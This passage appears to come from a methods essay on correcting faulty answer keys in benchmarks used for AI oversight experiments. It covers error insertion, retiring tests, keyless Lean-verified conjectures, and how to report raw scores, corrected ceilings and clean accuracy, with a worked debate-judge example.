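A compromise is to start from a real solution that experts have verified and insert a known error. For some of their datasets, Recchia and colleagues had models introduce flaws, which experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote. The key then records where the error is as well as whether the solution is right. If a judge rejects a proof because of a harmless step 2 when the error is in step 5, the judge would be marked correct under an ordinary key, but the annotated key shows that the judge was lucky. This method still depends on the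 experts being right that the original was sound and that the inserted error matters.

Researchers can also retire a test, which makes sense when overseers have probably learned the key or when their clean accuracy is so close to 100% that no protocol could show an improvement. But retiring a test breaks the comparison with older results, and the replacement also needs an audit, as OpenAI found with SWE-Bench Pro.

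Some newer tests need no answer key. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two conjectures. A wrong key can't lower that score, although someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. The approach has limited use for oversight, because researchers can score a judge's verdict on a conjecture only after someone has settled it.

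Repair is the better choice for most oversight experiments. Their question sets are small enough to check in full, and researchers can rescore existing judgements whenever the question stays the same.

### What to report

Guo asks model developers to publish accuracy on corrected labels next to the original figure, and asks the maintainers of tests built from model failures to publish corrected answers. Both requests also suit oversight experiments, because the original score allows comparison with earlier papers and the corrected key lets other experts challenge the corrections. Correction doesn't always change rankings much. When Guo rescored the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard against the classes actually in each picture, models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

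A results line should also give the number of distinct questions separately from the number of judgements, and an interval for the ceiling. If auditors checked only a sample of the keys, this is the sampling interval. If they checked every key, the remaining uncertainty comes from their disagreements. In the 100-item example, suppose two auditors both rejected 8 keys and disagreed about 4 more, and a third expert then rejected 2 of those 4. The ceiling is 90%, with a range from 88% if all four disputed keys were wrong to 92% if all four were right.

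Clean accuracy and the match rate on miskeyed items complete the line. Without them, a reader who saw a score of 84% and a ceiling of 90% might conclude that the overseer fell only 6 points short of perfect, when it was wrong on 12 of the 100 questions. For a debate judge with the results in the example, the line would read:

> Debate had a raw score of 84% (95% interval 76–90%) on 100 distinct questions, each judged once. Auditors checked every key and put the ceiling at 90%, with a range of 88–92% that reflects their disagreements. Clean accuracy was 90% (81 of the 90 correctly keyed questions, 95% interval 82–95%). On the 10 miskeyed questions, 3 judgements matched the wrong key (30%, 95% interval 11–60%).
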